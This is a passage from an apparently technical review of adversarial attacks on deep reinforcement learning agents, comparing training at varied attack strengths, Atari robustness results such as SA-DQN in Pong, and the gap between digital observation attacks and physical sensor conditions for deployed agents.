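Suppose crossing the bridge is worth 10 without an attack and −10 under the worst one. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the attack must leave the agent able to achieve at least −10 + 0.6 × 20 = 2. The method adds a network that estimates the return at each attack strength, and uses these estimates to choose the attack's strength. WocaR-DQN also adds a network that estimates the return under attack, but uses it to guide the agent rather than to limit the attacker.

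Schott and colleagues tested the method on a SAC agent controlling HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Training at randomly chosen strengths gave broader protection, and training with the reward-preserving attack at $\alpha = 0.6$ gave better results still, both on clean observations and at every attack strength tested.

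These results fit the Atari pattern in which SA-DQN, trained for a budget of 1/255, withstood PGD in Pong at 3/255 and collapsed at 5/255. They do not establish that varying the attack strength would help a DQN, because robot control has continuous actions and the attack in these experiments limits the total length of the change rather than the change to each input. The idea would be convenient to test on an RS-DQN student, whose attack strength can vary without affecting the Q-network's targets.

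### From Atari screens to physical sensors

The usual Atari attacker writes directly to the network's input. Korkmaz lists other assumptions about this attacker, including access to the agent's perception system and training details, and enough computing power to alter observations in real time. PA-AD also needs millions of frames of practice against the victim. Someone who can only place an object in front of a camera or shine a light at it lacks this control, so a DQN's collapse in Pong does not show that such a person could defeat a deployed agent.

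A high score under attack also does not show that the agent would be safe. Sensor noise and rounding could erase a change of one brightness step, so a physical attacker would have to make larger changes than the attack budget allows. Glare, a dirty lens or a slightly rotated camera can also change many pixels without any attacker. Korkmaz's rotations and shifts resemble these conditions more closely than PGD does, although they are also digital edits to a game screen.

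Atari scores also measure harm differently from most physical tasks. A missed ball in Pong loses one point and play resumes, while one wrong action by a car can end the journey. An average over 50 games is a poor measure of such rare events. Mohan and colleagues' library can report the average of an agent's worst outcomes as well as its mean, which would be more informative for a vehicle. That average would still have to come from tests with the vehicle's own sensors, since the same algorithm gave very different results even in the two small simulations in RoAd-RL.
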